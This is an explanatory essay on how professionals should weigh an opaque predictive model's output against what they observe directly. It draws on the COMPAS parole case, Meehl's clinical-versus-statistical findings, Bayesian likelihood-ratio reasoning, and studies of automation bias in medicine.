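# How professionals should act when an opaque model contradicts observable evidence

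## Opaque models, direct observation and the two ways to go wrong

Predictive models now inform many decisions that professionals used to make by examining the case themselves, such as whether to admit a patient or release a prisoner. Often the professional cannot see how the model produced its output. This becomes a problem when the output conflicts with something the professional can observe, because they must choose between two pieces of evidence and can inspect only one.

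A parole case from New York shows such a conflict. In July 2016 Glenn Rodríguez went before the state parole board. He had been in custody since he was sixteen for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer working at the Legal Aid Society, reported in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) that he had no disciplinary infractions in ten years, had volunteered for a youth program for eleven years, and had a job and a home waiting outside. The board denied him parole, and one of its reasons was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". American courts and parole boards use COMPAS software to score risk, and its maker, Northpointe, treated the scoring formula as a trade secret.

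Rodríguez thought one answer on his form was wrong. New York's version of COMPAS uses two inputs about conduct in prison: the official disciplinary record, and question 19, which asks whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked yes. Neither Rodríguez nor the board knew how much question 19 counted, which would ordinarily have ended the matter. But he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar histories who would show him their forms. One form matched his in everything except question 19. Then an evaluator reassessed another prisoner and changed the answer to question 19 from yes to no, and that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

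This evidence is good but indirect, because the score that fell belonged to someone else. Rudin, Wang and Coker stress in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that Rodríguez could not show how the error had affected his own score. A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody reran the assessment. In January 2017 Rodríguez returned to the parole board with the same high score, told the commissioners that it did not represent him, and won parole.

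So the board reached opposite decisions six months apart, even though the score was the same. The score conflicted with direct observation, meaning evidence about the case that a professional gathers first-hand, here by reading a file and interviewing the man. But the score also depended partly on an evaluator's opinion, which was fed through a formula that nobody in the room could check.

New York's parole board also denies release to people with low risk scores. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of parole denials and found low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest in 85 percent of them, although the sample was not representative and contained only denials.

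### What makes a model opaque

An opaque model is a predictive system whose user cannot see how it gets from inputs to output. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. Disclosure addresses only the second cause, so a deep neural network stays opaque even if its maker publishes every number in it. COMPAS, by contrast, looks fairly simple. According to its documentation, the software turns 137 questionnaire items into a handful of subscales, multiplies each subscale and two age variables by weights, and adds the results. Anyone with the weights could check a score, but the documentation gives each weight only as the letter "w".

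Disclosure would therefore help a great deal with COMPAS but much less with a neural network. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not recognize any trade secret privilege in criminal proceedings. The secrecy has nonetheless lasted. In a 2023 *Times Union* op-ed, the law professor Martha Rayner still criticized the New York board's use of the tool for its lack of transparency, according to Fordham Law News (2023).

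Opacity of either sort makes a conflict harder to settle because it hides input errors and keeps the professional from knowing what the model has already taken into account. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1 percent of the entries on a form with more than 130 of them, over half of all forms will contain a mistake (73 percent with 130 entries and independent errors). COMPAS recidivism scores, for example, leave out the seriousness of the current charge, so a Florida man charged with kidnapping, who had no earlier offenses, received the lowest possible score. Judges are supposed to consider the current crime separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

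Such errors also happen with transparent models. Rudin and colleagues describe a California defendant with a long record who went free before trial because someone mistyped his criminal history into a very simple scoring system. He then murdered a bystander. A transparent formula does give people a chance to catch the mistake, and in this field it may be just as accurate. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

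### Four outcomes and two tendencies

An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. A risk score is not strictly a recommendation, but it works as one once a board treats a "high" score as a reason to refuse. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the professional may follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Professional follows | Professional overrides |
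|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct reliance | Detrimental override (under-reliance) |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Corrective override |

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The term describes a professional's pattern of decisions across many cases. It requires telling good advice from bad, which nobody can do perfectly, partly because the correct answer usually becomes known only after the decision, if at all.

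Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, takes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes the two kinds of error that result among clinicians. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

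Both forms appeared in an experiment on prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8 percent compared with no alerts, while incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than people working without it. When it raised a false alarm, some participants acted on it. Those who made omission errors may never have experienced a conflict between the software and the evidence, because they may have taken the software's silence as clearance and stopped looking.

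Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative, which leads to detrimental overrides. Neither tendency can be inferred from a single case. A doctor who follows a wrong output when nothing she can observe contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias, and one unlucky override does not show algorithm aversion.

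### Why agreement is weak evidence

Researchers often measure how far advice moves people with a quantity called weight on advice (or weight of advice):

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20 percent, sees that the model puts it at 60 percent, and settles on 30 percent. She has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the model's figure, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight measures only the model's influence, so a weight of 1 can be excellent or harmful depending on whether the model is right.

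Agreement rates have the same weakness, but worse. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases. One officer overrides only the 20 wrong recommendations and gets all 100 cases right. Another overrides 20 correct ones and gets only 60 cases right. Both agree with the model 80 percent of the time. A third officer accepts every recommendation, which gives perfect agreement and 80 correct decisions without exercising any judgment.

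A person may also agree with a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that if someone's first judgment already matched the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. The paper therefore counts only cases where the two differ, using a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues. It measures how often people switch when they started out wrong and the model was right, and how often they hold firm when they started out right and the model was wrong. Ideally both shares equal 1. Someone who always defers scores 1 on switching and 0 on holding firm, a difference that an agreement rate would not show.

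Such measures need a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Experimenters can require one, but a parole board that finds the score already in the file has no first judgment to record. The experimental findings also may not carry over to an experienced clinician or judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them used novices.

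### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

Whether professionals should override a model at all depends partly on how their judgment compares with a formula's. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared the two in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" for an expert weighing the information informally and "statistical prediction" for combining it by a fixed rule based on past frequencies. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, mostly about success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better, according to a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

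In one of those studies, in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 facts about each of 1,000 Illinois prisoners as favorable or not, and counted the favorable ones to predict how each prisoner would do on parole. By Meehl's figures, two prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed (85 and 80 percent correct, against 76) but much worse at predicting who would fail (30 and 51 percent, against 69), even though they could set doubtful cases aside. The exact margin is uncertain, because Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives different figures for the count: 86 percent for success and 51 percent for failure, using a cutoff of ten favorable factors.

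The general result has held up well. Recht cites a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues that covered 136 predictions. The mechanical method was better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, and the clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6 percent. The rest were close.

Recht argues that the terms of the contest nearly guarantee this outcome. Among cases that look identical in the data, the event happened in some share q. A forecaster gives each of these cases a probability p and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average penalty, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², is smallest when p equals q, the frequency that a statistical rule tries to estimate. If q is 0.9, the average penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.13 for a forecast of 0.7. This reasoning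 depends on the future resembling the past, and Recht warns that rules become outdated as populations change. He also objects to letting averages decide everything, because the people affected care about their own case.

Meehl himself saw where the argument stops. In his example, a table shows that a certain Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays. This Friday, however, he has a broken leg. An observer who knows this will put the probability near zero, and will be right to. The leg is private information: something predictive that the professional knows and the model does not use. It does not refute the statistics, since a table for Fridays with a broken leg would also show a figure near zero. Nobody has compiled that table. (The error on Rodríguez's form was a different sort of problem. There the formula had the relevant fact and had it wrong.)

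Direct observation does sometimes give professionals an advantage over a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, acknowledge some medical studies in which doctors, having seen the patients, predicted better than the formula. In one, a specialist who had taken the history and done the physical examination predicted survival better than APACHE-II, an intensive care scoring system. A later version of the system outperformed such judgments.

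Yet extra information often does not help. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Pennsylvania parole interviewers, who met the prisoners and also had their records. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted how parolees did over the following year; the largest correlation was 0.06. Predictions based on three facts from the file had a correlation of 0.22, which is better but still poor. The follow-up could include only people the board had released, a limitation known as selective labels, where outcomes are visible for some decisions and not for others. This probably does not explain the whole gap, since the board released about 85 percent.

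People also do badly when they start from a formula and try to improve on it. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants picked the winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed this rule less often. On average, both groups would have done better by following it every time. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had studied such adjustments in only a few settings.

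A professional who ignored every exception would sometimes be absurdly wrong, but people see far more exceptions than there are. Meehl proposed tracking how often the clinician is right when he insists that a case is different, and ignoring him if the table still does better. A broken leg passes that test easily because anyone can see it and it will almost certainly keep someone from going out for the evening. A strong impression from an interview may feel just as decisive to the interviewer, but in Pennsylvania such impressions predicted almost nothing.

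## How much an observation should count against a model's output

How much an observation should count against a model's output depends on how much more or less often it occurs when the predicted event happens than when it does not, among cases with the same model inputs. Professor Glotz's broken leg should therefore overturn a 90 percent forecast, while a parole interviewer's impression should hardly change one.

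### The odds rule

The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then takes this form:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of making the observation if the patient is ill (or the event will happen), divided by the chance of making it if not. Both chances must refer to cases that share the information the model has already used, a condition that is easy to overlook but can entirely determine the answer.

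A 90 percent chance that Glotz goes to the movies is odds of 9 to 1. If a broken leg is 500 times rarer on Fridays when people go to the movies than on Fridays when they stay home, learning that Glotz has a broken leg lowers the odds to 9 to 500, a probability of under 2 percent.

Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 5 percent chance of some illness, meaning that 5 percent of all patients who get this score are ill. The doctor then finds a sign that appears in 80 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 8. If the model did not use the sign or anything related to it, the odds of illness rise from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30 percent. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients with this score, 50 are ill and 40 of them have the sign, while 950 are healthy and 95 of them have it. So 40 of the 135 patients with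 the sign are ill.

The model has not made a mistake here. Its figure is still correct for the 1,000 patients as a group, and the doctor simply knows something more about 135 of them. (For the other 865, the probability drops to just over 1 percent.)

If the model has already made full use of the sign, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5 percent. Raising it to 30 percent would count the sign twice, though leaving it at 5 percent may feel wrong to a doctor who is looking at an alarming sign. A score of 5 percent that includes the sign means that the rest of the evidence was very reassuring. On that evidence alone, the probability would have been about 0.7 percent.

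Many real cases will fall in between. Suppose the model did not use the sign but did use a blood test that tends to be abnormal in the same patients, and that among patients with the same blood result, the sign appears in 60 percent of the ill and 20 percent of the healthy. The ratio is then 3, and the probability comes to about 14 percent. The drop from 8 to 3 is only an illustration. Nobody could work out its size from the 8 alone, because it depends on how the sign and the blood test are related, and estimating that requires records of patients who were checked for both.

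### When the action should change

A higher probability matters only if it changes what the professional does. Suppose treating a healthy patient has cost F (a false alarm) and failing to treat an ill one has cost M (a miss). At probability p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not treating has an expected cost of p × M. Treatment is the better choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

This threshold is 10 percent if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 20 percent if it is four times as bad.

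| How far the model used the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1 | 5% | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Partly (illustrative) | 3 | 14% | Treat | Do not treat |
| Not at all | 8 | 30% | Treat | Treat |

The doctor can also calculate how strong an observation would have to be to change the decision by dividing the odds at the threshold by the model's odds. Starting from 5 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 is enough to reach a 10 percent threshold, while a 20 percent threshold takes 4.75 and a 50 percent threshold takes 19. Judging whether the observation is that strong is much easier than estimating its ratio exactly. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 3 percent, so the model's 5 percent already justifies treatment and finding the sign would not change the decision. Not finding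 it could, because if the model did not use the sign, its absence lowers the probability to just over 1 percent, and she should not treat.

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, by Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, measured a ratio of this kind for doctors' intuitions in Flemish primary care. The ordinary clinical assessment is the equivalent of the model's output. Of the 3,369 children whose assessment did not suggest a serious illness, six were later hospitalized with a severe infection. Doctors had recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong for two of those six and for 44 of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Even this very strong signal raised the probability of severe infection only to 2 in 46, or about 4 percent, because the starting odds were so low. Acting on the feeling makes sense if a missed infection is more than 22 times as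 bad as a false alarm, which is easy to believe of meningitis. The ratio is imprecise because it rests on two children, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

But a larger cohort study of children with respiratory infections, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, found no strong evidence, after adjusting for other factors, that gut feeling was linked to a worse outcome over the next 30 days. Doctors reported gut feelings more often when the child's symptoms and examination already pointed to a more severe illness, so the feeling may have been mostly a reaction to signs that were already on the form. The feelings also strongly influenced whether doctors prescribed antibiotics or referred the child to a hospital. If some of that treatment worked, it would have hidden the feeling's predictive value.

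Two professionals can also accept the same probability and still act differently. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe an algorithm that warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. These doctors disagree about F and M in the formula, and improving the algorithm's accuracy would not settle that disagreement.

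### How the rule goes wrong

All of this assumes that the doctor is right about whether the sign is present. Suppose she misses it in a fifth of the patients who have it and reports it in a fifth of those who do not. She will then report it in 68 percent of ill patients and 26 percent of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 2.6, and the probability of illness is 12 percent instead of 30. Impressions from an interview can be much less reliable. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with what parolees later did, so their likelihood ratios must have been close to 1.

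The model's figure can be wrong too. If 15 percent of the patients who score "5 percent" are actually ill, the same sign should raise the doctor's estimate to 59 percent. She cannot discover this error from one patient, and a validation study from another hospital may not help. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Some outputs are not probabilities. A parole board that receives an 8 on a ten-point scale has no starting odds until it learns how often prisoners who scored 8 went on to break the rules.

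A different problem arises when the patient is unlike anyone in the model's training data, such as a child assessed with a model built on adults. The child's age is a reason to doubt that the 5 percent means anything for this patient, and to start instead from whatever is known about similar children, with a wide margin for error. It is not evidence for or against the illness, so it makes no sense to multiply the odds by a ratio for it. People seem to need help with such cases. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that, in experiments on predictions for outliers, a simple educational intervention combining warnings with endorsements brought participants 49 percent closer to the best prediction.

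A wrong input can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose the model does use the sign, but someone has entered it as absent. The sign is absent in 90 percent of healthy patients and 20 percent of ill ones, so the model will have divided the odds of illness by 4.5. Correcting the error means undoing that division and then multiplying by 8, for a combined factor of 36. The probability is then about 65 percent, compared with 30 percent if the model had never used the sign. This assumes that the sign is unrelated to the model's other inputs. The doctor cannot do this arithmetic with an opaque model, because she does not know how much weight the sign had. The only sound remedy is to correct the entry and run the model again. Nobody did that for Glenn Rodríguez, so the only score the parole board had was based on a wrong answer to question 19.

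### When the model and the professional share evidence

Working out how much of an observation the model has already used is the hardest part of the rule, and people tend to skip it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when this makes a model's advice harmful. They compared a person deciding alone, a model deciding alone, and a person deciding after seeing the model's output. The benefit of showing the output to the person is

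benefit = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioral penalty

The marginal value is how much a perfect reasoner would gain from the model's output on top of what she already knew. The behavioral penalty is the loss from using the output imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, a person would do better without the model.

The value a model adds to a professional's own judgment can be very different from the model's accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1 percent of people, and the doctor and the model each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1 percent. If the model flags the patient and the doctor finds nothing, the same arithmetic gives a chance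 of about 2 percent. But if the model reads the same X-ray as the doctor and summarizes the same features, she learns almost nothing new from its agreement, however accurate it is.

Amin and colleagues define information overlap as the share of the model's information that the professional already has. If a model draws on 100 equally informative facts and a doctor knows 60 of them, the overlap is 0.6. Amin and colleagues assume that the professional commits correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor observes a sign that the model already used to produce a 5 percent score, and she raises the score to 30 percent because of that sign.

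In their model the person estimates a quantity, and the loss is the average squared error. Let b be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone has, h the precision of the person's own evidence and a the precision of the model's output. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher figure means less noise. With λ for the overlap and T for b + h + a, the losses are:

person alone = 1 ÷ (b + h)

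model alone = 1 ÷ (b + a)

person with model = 1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T²

The term with λ is the loss due to overlap. Suppose all three precisions equal 1 and the overlap is 0.67. Alone, the person and the model each have a loss of 0.5. A perfect reasoner with access to both would reduce this to 0.455, so the marginal value of the model's information is 0.045. A person who double-counts the overlap reduces it only to 0.482, so she gains 0.018 and loses the other 0.027 to the behavioral penalty.

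The overlap determines which of three patterns follows as the model improves. The figures below again set b and h to 1, so a model with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the person.

| Overlap | What happens as the model improves |
|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | The person with the model does best until the model's precision reaches about 1.55; after that the model alone does best |
| Intermediate (0.67) | The model makes the person worse until its precision reaches 0.68; the two together do best up to about 1.10; after that the model alone does best |
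| High (0.85) | The person alone does best until the model's precision reaches 1; after that the model alone does best |

The boundary between low and intermediate overlap is always one half. Below it, most of the model's information is new to the person, and even a weak model helps someone who double-counts the overlap. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap depends on how much the person knows, and is 0.75 in this example. Above it, combining the person's judgment with the model's output is never the best option.

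These results are theoretical and assume a professional who knows exactly how accurate both sources are and whose only mistake is to ignore the overlap between them. Real people make other mistakes too. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The conclusion that the model alone eventually performs best also holds only if people never learn to use it better. A perfect reasoner would always gain something from her own additional evidence, so automation would never be the best choice.

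Nobody has yet measured the overlap coefficient in a hospital or a court, so a professional cannot look up whether hers is above one half. Amin and colleagues leave that measurement to future work, but they expect the coefficient to stay roughly stable as models improve, as long as the models draw on the same kinds of data. A new sensor or type of record would change it. The professional can therefore add most when she observes things that never reach the model, such as how a patient looks and moves during the examination. When she only rereads the same scan, her disagreement can still point to an error in the reading, but it adds no new facts about the patient.

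Even good records of each source separately may not be enough. Amin and colleagues cite a result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, except under restrictive conditions, no one can guarantee a combined prediction better than either source alone without information about how the two behave jointly. The doctor in the example therefore can't work out what to do when she has both the model's output and the sign just from knowing how accurate each one is.

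### Why splitting the difference fails

Many people deal with a disagreement by settling somewhere in the middle. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one version of this naive advice weighting. The person takes a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's,

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

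and uses much the same weight w every time, whether or not they know something valuable that the algorithm does not use.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a store will sell 100 units of a product this week. The manager's rough guess for an ordinary week is 80, but she is running a promotion that the algorithm has no data on, and she correctly expects it to add 40 units, so she predicts 120. The best prediction is 140, the algorithm's 100 plus the 40 from the promotion, because the algorithm is better at predicting ordinary weeks and only she knows about the promotion. If she instead gives the two predictions equal weight, she gets 110, and no other weighted average of 100 and 120 can reach 140 either. In a week without a promotion, averaging gives her 90, when she should have kept the algorithm's 100. Equal weighting therefore makes her adjust the algorithm's prediction too little when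 she has private information and too much when she has none.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. The task was artificial, and someone who has managed a store for years might do better. But the mistake comes from treating the algorithm's figure as a rival opinion instead of an incomplete calculation, and this has little to do with knowing the trade.

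The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose 2 percent of a doctor's patients have the illness in the earlier example. From this base rate and the sign alone, she would estimate this patient's risk at 14 percent. The model, using other information, gives 5 percent. Averaging the two gives 9.5 percent, but if their evidence is independent, the correct answer is 30 percent. Both estimates are above the usual 2 percent, so each reflects evidence that raises the patient's risk, and the combined evidence raises it further. The model's estimate therefore strengthens the case for treatment, even though it is lower than the doctor's.

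Some proposals for medical AI would average the clinician's judgment with the algorithm's output. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model", in which the clinician and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses, and adding and rescaling these gives a combined figure. This is a sensible way to reduce noise when both sets of probabilities are based on the same evidence and either could reflect a misreading of it, but it is the wrong method when they are based on different evidence.

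It may be better to ask people how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for what only they know, instead of asking for their own forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* calls this a "private information adjustment" and compares it with the usual request. The store manager would answer "plus 40", and her poor guess about ordinary weeks would not affect the forecast. The paper proves that the two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster, but that the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. Its advantage grows as people become less consistent in handling the data that the algorithm already uses, and shrinks if they are also inconsistent about their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these results.

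### Is a track record enough?

The odds rule starts from the model's figure, although users cannot see how the model produced it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is legitimate. Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that doctors may believe an opaque system's result if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. People can assess its reliability without following the calculation. Its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result merely reflects the model's own assumptions. Users can look at its track record and at what experts think of it.

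Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations would not solve the problem. A common remedy is to add a second program that shows what influenced the first, for instance with a heat map. But then the doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, which comes from a process she cannot inspect either. This is a strong argument against explanations added afterward, but a weaker one against a model simple enough to check by hand, like the three rules for predicting rearrest that Rudin describes, which needs no separate explanation. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on interpretable models could defeat the purpose of using AI, but that is persuasive only where the opaque model is more accurate. They are also not entirely consistent about transparency. In their abstract, they say that reliabilism "does not require transparency", but later they call transparency necessary, although not sufficient,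 for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, put more weight on the reasons behind a judgment. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, each with similar confidence. She could ask a colleague what he had noticed. Without that information from the algorithm, they argue, it is hard to say how much weight its answer deserves. Even so, they write that deferring to it "would seem like a reasonable choice", given that its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts (quoted in Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*).

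That argument for deferring is sound only if the dermatologist and those experts had the same evidence. If they judged only photographs, and she has also felt the lesion and heard that it has been bleeding for a month, deferring would mean ignoring evidence that none of them had.

A good track record justifies the model's odds, but the doctor cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure whether those odds already include her observation. She needs to know at least which inputs the model uses. She may not need to know how it combines them, and in a second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a list of the inputs was enough to improve people's adjustments. In principle, a detailed track record could even replace the list. If a hospital had records of 135 earlier patients who scored 5 percent and had the sign, and 40 of them turned out to be ill, the doctor would know that the risk was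 about 30 percent without knowing anything about the model. So the reliabilists are right that reasons are not strictly required. But hospitals will rarely have such records for an unusual observation, and without them the professional has to reason about what the model could have taken into account.

Believing a result is also different from being justified in acting on it, as Durán and Jongsma themselves insist. One reason is that a professional has to answer for the decision. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* points out that people expect doctors to be able to explain how they reached a diagnosis, at least afterward. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they do not fully understand. The comparison is limited, because a radiologist can examine the image a scanner produces, but a risk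 score alone gives a doctor nothing to examine.

Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that reliability would not settle. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines allow either choice, and the patient is worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. The doctor may think the system has underestimated the risk of bleeding, in which case the odds rule applies. Or she may accept its estimates but give more weight to the harm a bleed would do to this patient, in which case the disagreement is about the threshold. If the system reports only its recommendation, she cannot tell which kind of disagreement it is.

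## Why professionals follow a model against what they see

Professionals often follow a wrong model because its output changes which evidence they collect and how hard they look for more. They also accept advice they have doubts about. Most of the studies behind these findings are small or artificial, and staff at a real child-welfare hotline resisted faulty scores fairly well.

### How acting on a label protects it

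Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a chance to learn from experience that an AI's labels were meaningless. The physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, imagined treating a fictitious disease with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 patients, one at a time, 30 labeled as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians were told that an AI had assigned the labels. For each patient, they chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

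The labels were uninformative in both experiments, because patients in the two groups recovered at the same rates. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
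| "Low-sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 68 |
| Rating for "low-sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices help explain why they kept believing the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients. About 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. The group that was supposed to respond better did recover more often, but only because the physician had treated more of its patients with a drug that worked.

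A fair test of the labels would compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate. But a physician who withholds the drug from "low-sensitivity" patients sees fewer of the recoveries that could contradict the label. In the second experiment, the average physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, but only about 8 "low-sensitivity" ones. A physician who remembers how many patients recovered but forgets how many were treated will conclude that the label was right.

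Vinas and colleagues use the term "causal illusion" for the belief that a useless drug works. They say this illusion tends to arise when people give a treatment often and patients often recover. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more of the "low-sensitivity" patients rated the drug as more effective for those patients. The correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second, but these correlations don't prove that the extra doses caused the higher ratings.

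Physicians in the second experiment had limited evidence that the drug did nothing for "highly sensitive" patients. The average physician had to compare 23 or 24 treated patients with only 6 or 7 untreated ones. With so few untreated patients, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 20 points or more about a third of the time, so a careful physician could have kept believing that the labels meant something. But chance does not explain why the drug's average rating was 68 when it did nothing.

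The task was also very artificial. Physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, so no symptom or medical history could contradict it, and they could discover the error only by keeping a tally of outcomes. The instructions also didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues think that participants probably assumed someone had, and that they would have taken the outcomes more seriously if the instructions had called the system experimental. A doctor with good reason to trust a label should need to see more than 60 patients before giving it up. Physicians also saw the label before forming their own view, and asking for their opinion first might have weakened its influence.

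The effect may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither the physicians' attitudes toward AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

### When the model's silence stops the search

Radiologists have the evidence in the image in front of them, but they still have to find it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

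| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how often the same radiologists would have misread those 12 mammograms without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from isolated or weakly designed studies, which do not establish how big the effect is or whether it persists.

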